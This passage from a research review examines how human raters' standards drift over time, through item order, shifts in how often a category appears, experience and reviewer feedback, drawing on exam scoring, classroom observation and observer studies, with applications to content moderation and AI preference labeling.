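That fall brought the workers closer to the right answer. The task was to place each circle within the whole set, so the correct average for a set of ten is 5.5, even if all ten circles are large. If the workers had been judging against a fixed standard, as someone marking posts as harmful is supposed to do, the same adjustment would have been an error.

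### Can a formula undo the effect?

Wang and Pananjady propose a model in which a worker scores each circle by its rank among those seen so far. If r is that rank, counted from the smallest, and t is the circle's position in the sequence, the score is r / (t + 1) plus random error. The first circle gets 1/2 before the error is added, because the worker has nothing to compare it with. If every order is equally likely, r / (t + 1) has the smallest average squared error of any guess the worker can make about where the circle will fall in the full set.

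The table shows what the model predicts when the smallest circle comes first and the second smallest comes last.

| Position (t) | True rank among all five | Rank among circles so far (r) | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 |

The last circle gets a lower score than the first, although it is larger. Of 50 workers who saw this order, 25 correctly remembered afterwards that the last circle was larger, but 16 of those 25 had scored it lower than the first.

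The correction uses an algorithm that takes each circle in turn, finds the rank that would best explain its score at that position, and inserts the circle at that rank in a list of the earlier ones. The last circle scored 0.33 at position 5, which implies a rank of 2, since 2/6 is 0.33. The algorithm therefore correctly places it between the first circle and the other three.

Real workers have some idea of the range beforehand. The algorithm can allow for this by treating each worker as if she had already seen a certain number of circles, and the larger that number is, the less the algorithm changes her scores. In the experiment with two groups, the corrected scores beat the raw scores when that number was five or ten, but did badly when it was zero. The correction also improved the ranking for the order in the table. In the experiment that used all 120 orders, though, the raw scores generally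 did well and the algorithm overcorrected. The correction therefore seems most useful when the order is badly lopsided, and a manager who can shuffle the items may not need it.

### When clear cases become rare

A change in the mix of items can change what a rater counts as an example of a category. In Levari, Gilbert and colleagues' *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), 21 students judged whether each of 1,000 dots was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and each appeared for half a second. Half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout for one group, while for the other group that share stayed at half for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6 percent by dot 351.

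The first group judged the last 200 dots much as they had judged the first 200. The second group's idea of blue widened as blue dots became rare, so they called more of the in-between dots blue at the end than at the start.

The researchers ran six more studies, mostly with a few dozen students each:

- The effect still appeared when they told people that blue dots would become less common.
- It appeared when they asked people to judge consistently, and also when they offered $10 bonuses to the five most consistent. The bonus seems to have reduced the effect without removing it.
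- It appeared when the share of blue dots dropped suddenly instead of gradually.
- It reversed when blue dots became more common, and people then called fewer in-between dots blue.
- When threatening faces became rare, people judged more of the ambiguous faces to be threatening.
- When unethical research proposals became rare, people rejected more of the ambiguous proposals.

The same thing could happen to a content moderator. If an automatic filter started removing the worst posts before she saw them, she might begin to mark mild insults as harmful. An analyst who looked only at the share of posts she flagged would then underestimate how much the filter had improved her queue.

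However, people in other experiments reacted to rare targets in the opposite way. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of simulated airport bags containing weapons from 50 to 2 percent in a 2007 study, people missed a much larger share of the weapons. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suspected that feedback explained the difference. They reduced the share of blue dots from 50 to 10 percent and had people judge dots both with and without being told after each answer whether it was right.

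The 51 people in the analysis widened their idea of blue when they got no feedback, as in the original study, and narrowed it when they did. Lyu and colleagues think that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and try to make up for it, while people with feedback notice that many of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious.

A second experiment, which used rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results with one exception. People who did the version with feedback first stayed cautious in the version without it, and their category didn't widen. Lyu and colleagues also cite research in which fingerprint examiners showed no shift in either direction without feedback. So the widening doesn't always happen, and recent training may prevent it.

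Moderators rarely get feedback on every post, so their situation is closer to the version without feedback. But unlike the people judging dots, they have written guidelines and occasional corrections. Lyu and colleagues didn't test delayed or occasional feedback, so their results don't show which way a moderator's standard would move.

### Getting used to harmful content

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. A slur that shocked a moderator in her first week may hardly register in her tenth, and she may stop flagging it. The fall in hate speech labels over 50 tweets is consistent with habituation, but tiredness or the order the tweets happened to appear in could explain it equally well. None of these experiments measured how strongly people reacted to harmful material, so they are at best indirect evidence of habituation.

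A moderator could also become more tolerant without becoming numb to abuse. If she moves to a queue with much worse abuse, mild insults may seem harmless by comparison, just as in-between dots seemed less blue when blue dots became common. To tell these explanations apart, a manager could keep the mix of posts constant for several weeks and repeat some borderline posts without telling her. If she still flagged fewer of them over time, a change in the mix couldn't be the reason, though fatigue might be.

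In the dot study, seeing the same mix of dots 1,000 times didn't change what people called blue. But dots aren't upsetting, so this result is little evidence of how people respond to months of viewing abusive content.

### Which effects could last?

An item's influence on later judgments should disappear within a few items. With the values of b in the translation data, it would be negligible after two or three items, even for the rejected workers. It also weakened as good workers got used to the task.

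A shift in the range of items is more likely to cause lasting drift. In the original dot study, people still counted more shades as blue in the last 200 trials, which began 450 dots after the mix had stopped changing. Nobody tested them the next day, so we don't know whether the change outlasted the session. If the new mix continues, though, the rater has no obvious reason to return to her old standard. Raters of AI responses may be in this position if the responses keep getting better.

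Experience could protect against such a shift. Suppose a rater judges each item by its rank among everything she has seen. She has seen 50 items, and one response ranks above 30 of them, or 60 percent. Then she sees 500 more items, all better than that response, which now ranks above only 30 of 550, or about 5 percent. If she had started with 5,000 items and the response had ranked above 3,000 of them, after the same 500 it would still rank above 3,000 of 5,500, or about 55 percent. But raters forget, and a veteran who compares new items mainly with last week's would have much less protection.

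### What random order does and doesn't remove

Mathur and colleagues recommend showing each rater the items in a different random order. The influence of the previous item then becomes noise that tends to cancel when several raters' scores are averaged. If all raters share one random order, each item follows the same item for every rater, so its score stays biased however many raters there are. Averages over many items should still be fair, because no type of item is more likely than another to follow a weak one. If each item has only one label, separate random orders prevent a systematic bias but leave the noise in each label.

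Showing items in random order spreads a change in raters' standards evenly over the different types of item, but doesn't prevent the change. If the trends in the tweet data are real, the overall share of hate speech labels was about 1.4 percentage points lower than if everyone had kept the standard they applied to the first tweet, and the share of offensive language labels was about 2.2 points lower.

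Shuffling also does not change the proportion of each kind of item. If only 6 percent of the posts a moderator sees are clearly harmful, they will be rare in any order, and she may start to judge milder posts as harmful. This shift is likely to show only in her ratings of borderline reference items.

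## Do expert raters settle on a stable standard over years?

If wide experience makes raters less sensitive to a run of unusual items, people who have rated for years should have the most stable standards. Testing this requires long-term records of the same raters, and most such records come from exams and classroom observation.

### Why exams and classrooms keep the longest records

Exam boards give the same kind of test every year and have to show that a score means the same thing each time. Scores that depend on the rater can also get a board into legal trouble. Boards therefore check raters with reference items and often pay a second rater to score the same responses. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) cites research from 1998 in which 78 percent of the American state education departments that used open-ended questions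 employed two or more raters.

Classroom observers score lessons against a rubric for good teaching. ICPSR's *Measures of Effective Teaching* describes an archive that covers more than 800 trained raters and over 15,000 lesson videos. Its 2.4 million scored items include the scores the project used to check the raters, so researchers can study the raters as well as the teachers. Public preference datasets, by contrast, often lack even reliable rater IDs.

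Exam scoring has a lot in common with professional AI labeling. Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, describes how one American testing program hired and managed its raters. Applicants needed a four-year degree, an interview and references. They studied a rubric and sample answers, practiced with feedback, and then had to score at least seven out of ten answers exactly right in one of two tests. Those who passed worked in teams under a leader, either on site or at home, and about 5 percent of the answers they scored were reference items. The vendors that supply AI developers also train paid workers on detailed instructions before they judge responses in bulk. The main difference is that exam raters usually score one answer at a time and there is an official view of the right score, while preference raters compare two responses and may have only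 their own judgment to rely on.

### The first days and the next two years

*Trends in Classroom Observation Scores* (Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey, 2015) studied scores for 458 middle school teachers over two years. The observers used the secondary-school version of the Classroom Assessment Scoring System, a rubric for teaching and classroom interactions.

Average scores in such a study can rise because teachers improve, because the observers as a group become more lenient, or because a few observers change a lot. Casabianca and colleagues estimated a separate trend for each. They used B-splines, which are smooth curves made of short pieces joined together. These curves can follow a steep change in an observer's first week and a gentle one afterwards, while a straight line would fit the same rate of change to both periods.

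The observers' severity changed sharply in their first days of scoring, then kept drifting, and they never settled on a common level. According to the model, their severity differed more at the end of the study than at the beginning, despite their having had nearly two years to learn the same rubric.

Observers don't need to hold opposing views of good teaching for this to happen. It is enough if each one drifts independently. The variance of their severities at a later date is:

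Var(later) = Var(start) + Var(change) + 2 Cov(start, change)

Suppose the observers' severities have a standard deviation of 0.4 points at the start, and their changes over time have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the changes are unrelated to starting severity, the variances add, so the later variance is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 and the standard deviation grows to 0.5. For it to stay at 0.4, the correlation between starting severity and change would have to be about −0.38. Severe observers would have to tend to become more lenient and lenient ones more severe, and doing the work for longer gives them no obvious reason to do so.

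Casabianca and colleagues also found that these trends added only modest variance compared with the stable differences between observers. This is compatible with very large changes in the first days, because those days produced only a small share of the scores. For example, if an observer is a full point too severe for the first 5 of 200 days and then steady, her early severity adds a variance of 0.025 × 0.975, or about 0.024, to her scores. Stable differences between observers with a standard deviation of 0.5 points would add 0.25, about ten times as much.

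If a project can take only one precaution, having several observers score each teacher will probably help more than correcting for drift. The exception is when most observers work for only a week or two, because scores from the unstable early period would then make up much of the data.

### Can last year's severity predict this year's?

In *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination*, Lamprianou, Tsagari and Kyriakou (2020) followed a large group of raters who marked the writing paper of a national English examination between 2002 and 2014. They used one measure of severity and two of consistency. Individual raters were not stable on these measures, so it was difficult, though not impossible, to predict a rater's behaviour from one year's exam to the next.

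The stability of severity from year to year matters to a board that wants to correct a rater's scores using her record. Let r be the correlation between raters' severities in two successive years, and suppose the severities have the same variance, s², in both. Without correction, severity adds an error with variance s² to the scores. If the board corrects each rater's scores for all of last year's severity, the remaining error is the difference between her two severities, which has variance 2s²(1 − r). This is smaller than s² only if r is greater than 0.5. If r is 0.3, the correction would make the variance 40 percent larger. Multiplying last year's severity by r before using it would work better, but if r is 0.3, this would remove only 9 percent of the variance.

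Lamprianou and colleagues found that when the board retained its raters, the group developed more stable characteristics and was more predictable than individual raters. Years with low retention and many newcomers, which the researchers call "cultural shocks", made the group less stable. A rater's standard seems to depend partly on the people she works with. But a board might lose many raters in the same year that it changes the exam or the pay, and that change could also unsettle the raters who stay.

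Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou (2024) examined the influence of the group more directly in *Communal factors in rater severity and consistency over time*. They analyzed data from the speaking test of Finland's National Certificates of Language Proficiency from 2009 to 2019, covering 104 raters, 45 rounds of scoring and 59,899 examinees. Using a Rasch model like those described earlier and other regression models, they found that the raters as a group became somewhat more lenient. A change of lead examiner or a move between on-site and remote work could influence how raters behaved.

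In a second analysis of the same data, *All types of experience are equal, but some are more equal*, Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou found that raters became slightly more lenient as they gained experience, and that the size of the effect depended on the type of experience. The distinction matters because a rater who attends every session but hears few examinees gains a lot of one type and little of another.

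These two trends towards leniency may partly be the same trend, because raters who stay gain experience as the years pass. Raters who joined later help to separate the two. But if every session has new examinees, a shift shared by all raters could be mistaken for a change in the examinees' Finnish.

Raters who skipped sessions were more likely to be inconsistent. Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou interpret skipping as disconnection from the rater community, which would fit the cultural shocks in the English exam. The absent raters may also have forgotten some of the criteria, or those who skip sessions may be busier and less careful to begin with. Comparing the same person before and after a gap would help rule out that last explanation. Whatever the cause, a manager has good reason to treat a returning veteran a little like a newcomer and give her some extra reference items.

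Ahola (2016), in *Puhetta arvioinnista*, interviewed 18 raters of the Finnish test, and their answers suggest that experience and training help raters do the job and use the criteria. The raters may well be right, but someone who finds the criteria easier to apply could still have become more lenient without noticing.

### Are veterans more accurate than newcomers?

Experience seems to affect accuracy less than most people would expect. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, compared novices, experienced raters and team leaders who scored an English essay. According to Palermo's summary, the three groups were similarly accurate overall and changed in similar ways over time, but individual raters' accuracy varied significantly.

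Leckie and Baird suggested that some of that variation could come from interactions between raters and essays rather than from drift. For instance, a rater might score stories more accurately than arguments. Her accuracy would then vary with the essays she received, even if her standard never changed.

*Changes in the severity of marking*, a 2009 report on a national writing test in England, gives figures for similar groups and may well draw on the same data. Raters scored sample scripts at several points during the 2008 marking period, and the analysts compared their marks with those of an expert panel. On the shorter of two writing tasks, new raters were at first 0.9 marks too severe on average, and experienced raters 0.4 marks too severe. By the fifth check, the new raters had become half a mark more lenient and the experienced ones a quarter of a mark, so both groups were closer to the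 panel's marks and the gap between them had halved. On the longer task, even the higher-ranking raters were 0.8 marks too generous at the first check.

In this case the raters came to agree more closely, unlike the classroom observers. But they knew that these were checks and that they could lose their jobs if they did badly, so they may have been more careful than usual. The agency also used the checks to remove poor raters, which alone could have improved the averages.

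Palermo avoided the first of these problems because the reference answers in his study were hidden among ordinary work. His data consist of 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters gave to 15,087 reference answers in 2017. The answers were short pieces of student writing scored from 0 to 2, and the raters' scores differed from the experts' by 0.15 points on average. The group's accuracy didn't change meaningfully over the scoring season, though individuals' accuracy varied from day to day. Raters who had worked on nine or more scoring projects were no more accurate than those who had worked on fewer than four.

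This measure of accuracy ignores the direction of an error. A rater who was 0.15 points too severe at the start of the season and 0.15 points too lenient at the end would look equally accurate at both times. The study is therefore good evidence that raters didn't become less accurate, but weaker evidence that their standards stayed the same.

Veterans were no better than newer raters, even though boards stop inviting the worst raters back, which might by itself have made the veterans better. This suggests that experience adds little once everyone has passed the same entry test. The test had some predictive value, since raters who had been off by more than one point on a test answer were later slightly less accurate, by 0.02 points.

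Experienced raters also seem to drift when they judge more artistic work. Park describes a 1991 study by Myford in which people rated dramatic performances over a month. Their severity changed significantly, regardless of their expertise.

Exam boards in England let the most senior examiner make the final decision on what mark a script should get. Benton (2019), in *Which is better: one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers?*, tested this practice on 10,786 scripts from 724 exam papers. For each script, he had a mark senior examiners had settled on and marks from at least five junior examiners. He checked which better predicted how well the student did in other exams.

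The juniors' average was slightly better. In science and mathematics the difference was tiny, with an average correlation of 0.793 for the juniors and 0.788 for the senior mark. In subjects such as the humanities, where marking takes more judgment, the correlations were 0.771 and 0.744. This suggests that averaging the marks of several junior examiners can be a good substitute for using a more experienced one. It doesn't show that a typical junior is as good as the senior examiner, because averaging removes much of the juniors' individual error.

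### How a rater can become steadier while raters move apart

A rater's agreement with herself differs from her agreement with others, which may explain why these findings seem to conflict. In one record, communities of raters appear to become more stable over years of work, while in another, observers drift apart.

Experience can make each rater more consistent while turning random disagreement between raters into a lasting difference. Suppose two observers score lessons of the same borderline quality. In their first month, each gives such a lesson a 4 or a 5 with equal probability, so an observer who scores a lesson twice has a 50 percent chance of matching her first score, and the two observers agree with each other half the time. Two years later, one always gives these lessons a 4 and the other always gives them a 5, so each is perfectly consistent but they never agree.

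This would fit the research on essay raters that Davis cites, in which experience tended to improve raters' internal consistency but not necessarily their agreement with each other. But this isn't inevitable, and individual raters in the English exam remained hard to predict over many years. To agree with each other, raters probably need some contact with a shared standard, through colleagues, a lead examiner or reference items. The English and Finnish records both suggest this, although neither came from an experiment.

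Raters' stability probably also depends on the kind of work they rate. A three-point scale for a short piece of writing leaves less room for raters to apply their own standards than a rubric for the quality of a whole lesson. Hardy (2025), in *All that Glitters*, found that even experts' ratings of classroom teaching had very low reliability. Raters of open-ended work may therefore not be as steady as Palermo's.

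### When averaging removes drift and when it doesn't

With enough data, analysts can detect drift that is too small to matter. If the scores in Palermo's study were independent, a change in average error of 0.002 points between the first and second halves of the data would be statistically significant. The scores aren't independent, so the real threshold is higher, but it could still be far below anything a student would notice.

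Corey Palermo, Michael Bunch and Kirk Ridge (2019) examined how much drift in scoring changed students' final results, comparing reference items from the 2016, 2017 and 2018 rounds of a testing program used in several American states. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019), a summary by the researchers' employer, reports that scoring was fairly stable in mathematics and became slightly more severe for short answers in English. For essays, raters became slightly more severe on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on students' results was less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide.

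The effect on the total was small partly because some scores rose while others fell. Someone who used only one of the essay scores would see a larger change. Even a fraction of a point could affect a student at a pass mark, and the effect on some students may have been larger than the average of under a point.

Averaging several raters works in a similar way. Suppose every rater's severity has shifted by a shared amount a, and individual shifts around it are independent with variance v. If k raters score each item, the typical error (root mean square) that these shifts cause is:

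√(a² + v / k)

If all raters shift together by 0.2 points and their individual shifts have a standard deviation of 0.5, the error in their average score is 0.54 points for one rater, 0.32 for four and 0.22 for twenty-five. Adding more raters brings the error closer to 0.2 but never below it. A change of lead examiner or a slow change in the whole community, as in Finland, could cause a shared shift like this. Benton's comparison couldn't have detected such a shift, because a correlation stays the same if every examiner takes off two marks.

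Checks on agreement can miss shared errors too. In *What is in a Score?*, White (2025) re-examined observers' scores against master scores from the project that supplied Casabianca and colleagues' classroom data. Most of the observers' error was systematic, and some of it would not show up in an analysis of how well they agreed with each other. For instance, if all the observers overrate quiet classrooms, adding another who does the same won't make the scores more accurate.

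Averaging also fails when drift affects one side of a comparison more than the other. A school district might want to know whether a training course improved its teachers, and have observers score all the lessons from before the course in the autumn and all those from after it in the spring. If the observers have become more lenient by spring, the course will seem to have worked, however many lessons they score. If the lessons are recorded, the district could avoid this by having observers score the two sets in a shuffled order.

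Finally, a rater may become worse at telling good work from bad. Park examined monthly scores from a teacher certification test and a high school writing test, and simulated how different kinds of drift affected the sorting of essays into score categories. Changes in severity had a minimal effect, probably in part because the statistical model estimated and adjusted for each rater's severity. Changes in discrimination, which is how well a rater separates essays of different quality, harmed the sorting more.

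A manager can compensate for lower discrimination by hiring more raters, but this gets expensive. If the gap between a rater's average scores for good and bad essays halves while her random error stays the same, the manager needs four times as many raters to separate the essays equally well.

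## Does feedback from quality reviewers correct drift?

In many projects, raters learn about the shared standard mainly from quality reviewers, who check part of each rater's work and point out mistakes. Few studies have tested whether this feedback brings raters back to the standard, and in some experiments feedback moved them away from it.

### What raters learn from checks

The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) describes the usual way to monitor and correct exam raters. Managers compare each rater's scores on reference items with experts' scores. If a rater falls below a threshold, managers can retrain her, have others rescore her work, or dismiss her. In projects without expert answers, a reviewer may instead read some items a second time. The rater then typically receives an accuracy score and feedback on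 her mistakes.

Besides the intended standard, the rater may learn to recognize the reference items and may pick up the reviewer's tastes from second readings. If the reviewer dislikes exclamation marks, the rater may start to mark them down even though the guidelines don't mention them.

Feedback based on accuracy scores can push raters toward the middle of the scale. Suppose 85 percent of essays deserve a 2, 3 or 4 on a six-point scale, and managers count any score within one point of the expert's as agreement. A rater who gave every essay a 3 would reach 85 percent agreement without reading any of them. A conscientious rater won't do that, but she may learn to choose 3 whenever she is unsure.

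A reviewer's comments can push a rater too far in one direction. If a reviewer looks only at posts that a moderator marked as harmless, every correction will be towards "harmful", and the moderator may become too severe. Comments may also arrive after the rater has forgotten why she chose the score. Attali (2020), in *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*, writes that raters rarely get immediate feedback because producing it takes so much effort.

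In retraining, raters learn the trainer's interpretation of the guidelines along with the guidelines. The threat of removal may lead raters to keep their ratings close to their colleagues'. Removing raters can also raise average quality without improving anyone's work, and most Mechanical Turk workers who could see that they had fallen below a strict acceptance threshold left.

### Drift towards the mean

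In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) studied feedback given while raters scored an essay from the Golden State Examination, a Californian school test. They estimated each rater's severity in five successive periods and gave feedback to "table leaders", who interpreted it and reported to the raters. Over the five periods, the raters' severity drifted towards the mean. By contrast, Casabianca and colleagues found that differences in severity between classroom observers grew over two years.

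Feedback might explain why the essay raters converged. Hoskens and Wilson planned to check this against a control condition, but the comparison failed, and they believed contamination through the table leaders was the cause. A leader who has learned from the feedback that raters are too harsh on spelling, for example, can hardly forget it when she talks to raters who are supposed to get no feedback, and leaders may also talk to each other.

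Contamination can hide a real effect. Suppose feedback moves severe raters 0.3 points closer to the mean, but the leaders unintentionally pass on enough of it to move the control raters 0.2 points closer too. The experiment will then show a difference of only 0.1 points. It would be safer to assign whole tables, with their leaders, to one condition or the other and to keep the two sets of leaders apart.

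Drift towards the mean can also be an illusion. A severity estimate from one period contains random error, and the raters with the most extreme estimates tend to be those whose errors happened to be large. Their next estimates will usually be closer to average even if their severity hasn't changed. If severity is constant and the errors in different periods are independent, then:

expected next deviation from the mean = ρ × present deviation

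Here ρ is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between raters. If real severities and estimation errors both have a standard deviation of 0.3, ρ is 0.5. A rater who looks 0.6 points too severe in one period should then look about 0.3 points too severe in the next, even without feedback. A reviewer who gave her feedback in between will probably think it caused the improvement.

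An analyst can tell real convergence from this illusion by comparing the spread of severities across periods. The spread narrows if raters are converging but stays the same if only the errors are changing.

Even real convergence among raters can make some scores less accurate. If the group is half a point too lenient, a rater who was scoring correctly becomes too lenient by moving toward the group.

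Reviewers may need to correct more than severity. Hoskens and Wilson also found signs that raters tended to use extreme scores or favor certain categories, which a reviewer who reported only severity would miss. These habits were hard to detect over short periods.

### Telling examiners how severe they are

In *“On the same page”?*, Sturman, Ostini and colleagues (2017) told examiners how their ratings compared with their colleagues'. The examiners were general practitioners in Queensland who rated medical students from 1 to 7 on how they handled standardized patient cases. In July 2013, each examiner received a written summary of everyone's ratings over the previous 18 months. It gave each examiner's average and range, and highlighted significant differences between colleagues. Each examiner also received a code that identified only their own ratings.

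The examiners found this useful, but the researchers found no significant effect on their ratings after controlling for the difficulty of the cases. In a simpler comparison of ratings on diagnostic cases, examiners who had been more severe than the median raised their ratings by 0.37 points on average, and the more lenient ones lowered theirs by 0.18. Only the rise was significant, and its printed confidence interval (0.14 to 0.28) doesn't contain the estimate, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The researchers had also sorted examiners by their earlier ratings, so regression towards the mean would produce the same pattern even if the feedback had no effect.

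However, the study is also weak evidence that feedback doesn't work. Only eight of the sixteen examiners assessed students both before and after the feedback. For the other type of case, which tested how students managed a patient, the regression model had so many variables that only one degree of freedom was left to estimate the error. An effect would have to be nearly 13 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level.

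The study had no control group, and the examiners' severity was unstable even without feedback. The correlation between examiners' average ratings in 2012 and early 2013 was 0.42 for diagnostic cases and 0.18 for management cases. Because severity varied so much before the feedback, it would be hard to attribute a later change to it.

Sturman and colleagues also report that examiners judged their own severity less accurately after the feedback, but the correlations suggest the opposite, unless the researchers reversed one of the scales before the analysis. The correlations between self-rated severity and average ratings went from 0.29 and 0.67 to −0.52 and −0.80. Severe examiners give lower ratings, so a negative correlation should mean that examiners judge their own severity well.

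Seven examiners said they didn't plan to change anything. Another wondered whether more uniform marking would be any more valid. That doubt is reasonable because the summary showed which examiners differed from their colleagues but not which were right.

### Recertifying clinical raters

The raters in *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* did have agreed answers to learn from. Barwick, Urajnik and Moore (2012) followed practitioners in Ontario who rate how severely a child's problems affect areas of life such as school and home. They use eight scales, each scored 0, 10, 20 or 30. To become certified, practitioners attended a two-day workshop, discussed six written cases and had to score ten more with at most two errors on any scale. They scored another ten written cases one year and three years later.

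Agreement with the official scores stayed high over three years among 315 practitioners trained by a central team. Their average correlation for the total score was 0.990 at first, 0.989 after one year and 0.986 after three. Individual scales changed in different directions. The correlation for behavior towards others fell from 0.953 to 0.885 and then recovered to 0.945, while the correlation for school rose from 0.956 to 0.982. Another 140 practitioners, trained by someone in their own organization, did about as well. Barwick and colleagues warn that some of these changes may be spurious because they ran so many tests.

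The practitioners who remained may have been unusually reliable. After three years, 193 of the 315 centrally trained practitioners had results, but only 32 of the 140 trained internally did. All 315 had one-year results, compared with 61 percent of the certified practitioners outside the study, so the centrally trained sample may have come from people who had already completed their first recertification.

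As in Benton's comparison of examiners, the correlations couldn't have shown a uniform change in severity. The practitioners also knew they were taking a test, and its written cases were probably easier than real ones. Barwick and colleagues cite research in which reliability was 0.90 for written cases and 0.66 for data from actual cases.

| | Essay raters | General practitioners | Clinical raters |
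|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Passed on by table leaders | Written comparison with colleagues | Training and retesting on written cases |
| Measure | Estimated severity | Average ratings | Correlation with official scores |
| Group without feedback | Planned, but the comparison failed | None | None |
| Follow-up | Five scoring periods | 8 of 16 examined before and after | 193 of 315 and 32 of 140 after three years |
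| Result | Drift towards the mean | No clear effect | High agreement, small changes |

None of these studies had a usable control group, so they can't show how the raters would have changed without feedback. The clinical raters' results are the most encouraging, but their initial training may have been so thorough that they would have done just as well without retesting.

### How pairs can drift together

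Behavioral researchers in the 1970s often sent observers into homes and classrooms to record what children did. They checked the records by having two observers watch the same child and counting how often the two agreed. But observers who work together can develop a shared interpretation of a definition and keep agreeing while both move away from its original meaning, a problem called consensual observer drift.

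The most direct evidence comes from *The effects of feedback on observer reliability*, a laboratory experiment in which observers worked in pairs. The researchers measured how well partners agreed with each other and with a criterion record, which served as the right answer. Some pairs learned both results, some learned only how well they agreed with each other, and some got no feedback.

Observers improved on whatever they got feedback about. Pairs who learned how well they agreed with each other and with the criterion record improved on both measures, while pairs without feedback got worse on both. Pairs who learned only how well they agreed with each other came to agree more with their partners but less with the criterion record, so they became less accurate.

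Wildman's master's thesis *A Comparison of Two Training Procedures for Maintaining Inter-Rater Reliability* shows that agreement can also hide a difference between groups. Eight pairs of students recorded disruptive behavior in videos of nursery school children. A trainer taught four pairs, while the other four worked out their own interpretations of the written code. Agreement averaged about 66 percent in both groups, but the students with a trainer recorded significantly more disruptive behavior. Within each group, students agreed more with their own partners (70 percent) than with members of other pairs (62 percent).

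Observers can also adapt to the person who checks them. In *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data* (1973), Romanczyk, Kent, Diament and O'Leary found that observers agreed more with an assessor they could identify than with one they couldn't. The observers had shifted their criteria towards those of the assessor they knew about. When the checks were secret, their agreement with both assessors was substantially lower. If a reviewer announces his checks, high agreement may therefore reflect raters adjusting to his criteria.

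### What happens when raters think nobody is checking

Reid (1970), in *Reliability assessment of observation data*, found that observers became much less accurate when they believed nobody could check their work. Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, tested whether expecting later checks would prevent this. They trained 18 students to code videos of mothers and children, and told each to expect no further checks, announced checks, or random checks on about a fifth of their work.

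Average agreement with the criterion record fell from 81 percent in the last training session to 65 percent in the next. It fell in all three groups, and the differences between them weren't significant. Students who expected announced checks did better on check days than on the days around them. With only six students per group, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from random checks.

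Some of the fall in agreement may have come from the videos. The students saw the segments in the order of filming, and agreement tended to be lower on more complex segments. But this wouldn't explain why agreement in the announced-check group rose on the days of the checks.

In *The Efficacy of the Spot-Check Procedure in Maintaining the Reliability of Data*, Reid and DeMaster saw a much larger fall in one pair of observers, whose agreement dropped from 82 to 27 percent once they believed that checks had ended. Two other pairs, who expected announced checks, agreed on 76 and 72 percent of entries on the two days with checks, but only 57 to 66 percent on most other days.

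These two pairs then happened to attend a lecture about Reid's earlier experiment with secret checks. Their agreement rose almost to its training level that day and fell again the next. The brief recovery suggests that these observers still knew how to apply the code but had become less careful, in which case retraining would be the wrong remedy. Three pairs are too few to show how large such effects usually are.

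### More agreement, less accuracy

An invented example shows how feedback about agreement could mislead a manager. Two moderators mark posts as harmful or harmless. Their work includes 200 reference posts that no reviewer has discussed with them. Thirty of these are sarcastic insults, which the guidelines count as harmful.

In month 1, the moderators disagree about all 30 insults, and each is right about half of them. Their reviewer tells them their agreement is too low, so they talk it over and decide that sarcasm is harmless. By month 3, both get all 30 insults wrong, and nothing else has changed.

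| | Month 1 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 140 | 140 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 40 |
| One right, one wrong | 50 | 20 |
| Agreement | 75% | 90% |
| Each moderator's accuracy | 82.5% | 75% |

Accuracy falls further if an expert settles the disagreements. In month 1, she corrects 50 disputed posts, so 190 of the 200 final labels are right. In month 3, she sees only 20, and the 30 misjudged insults go through without review. Only 160 final labels are right, so accuracy falls from 95 to 80 percent while agreement rises.

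### What makes feedback useful

The experiment with pairs suggests that feedback should compare raters with a fixed standard outside the group. Trend scoring, which Donoghue and Sgammato examine in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, can provide that standard from previously scored work, but raters who match the old scores also repeat the mistakes in them. The Center for Assessment notes that programs that adjust scores for drift usually aim only to make the two scoring occasions comparable, whether or not the earlier scoring was better.

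Managers also need fresh reference items. Once a reviewer has discussed an item with a rater, the rater's later answer to it shows whether she remembers the discussion. If her accuracy rises on discussed items but not on new ones, she has learned the answers without learning the standard. To guard against this, a manager can keep some reference items out of all feedback and retire the others after use. Explaining each correction should also help raters apply it to new items, though the evidence, such as Davis's study of English teachers, is mostly indirect.

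The timing of the checks matters too. Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, distinguishes drift within a scoring session from differences between sessions. A morning calibration meeting may get raters to apply the same standard, but only later checks will show who has drifted by the afternoon.

Sometimes the guidelines need correcting more than the rater does. The Center for Assessment describes a rubric that required a "thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two details that "clearly support" the argument. A revised version required only the relevant concept and two supporting details. Changes of this kind improved agreement by up to 30 percent. Raters can agree more easily on whether an answer contains two details than on whether it is thorough. But a manager should check that the simpler rubric still rewards the qualities that matter.

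### When there is no correct answer

Heavy feedback is harder to justify when the guidelines don't determine the answer. If both kettle answers are correct and the guidelines don't mention length, a reviewer who marks the long one as the wrong choice is only expressing a preference. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer the short answer, and after several corrections 95 percent choose it. Agreement has improved, but the data now make the reviewer's preference look much more common than it is.

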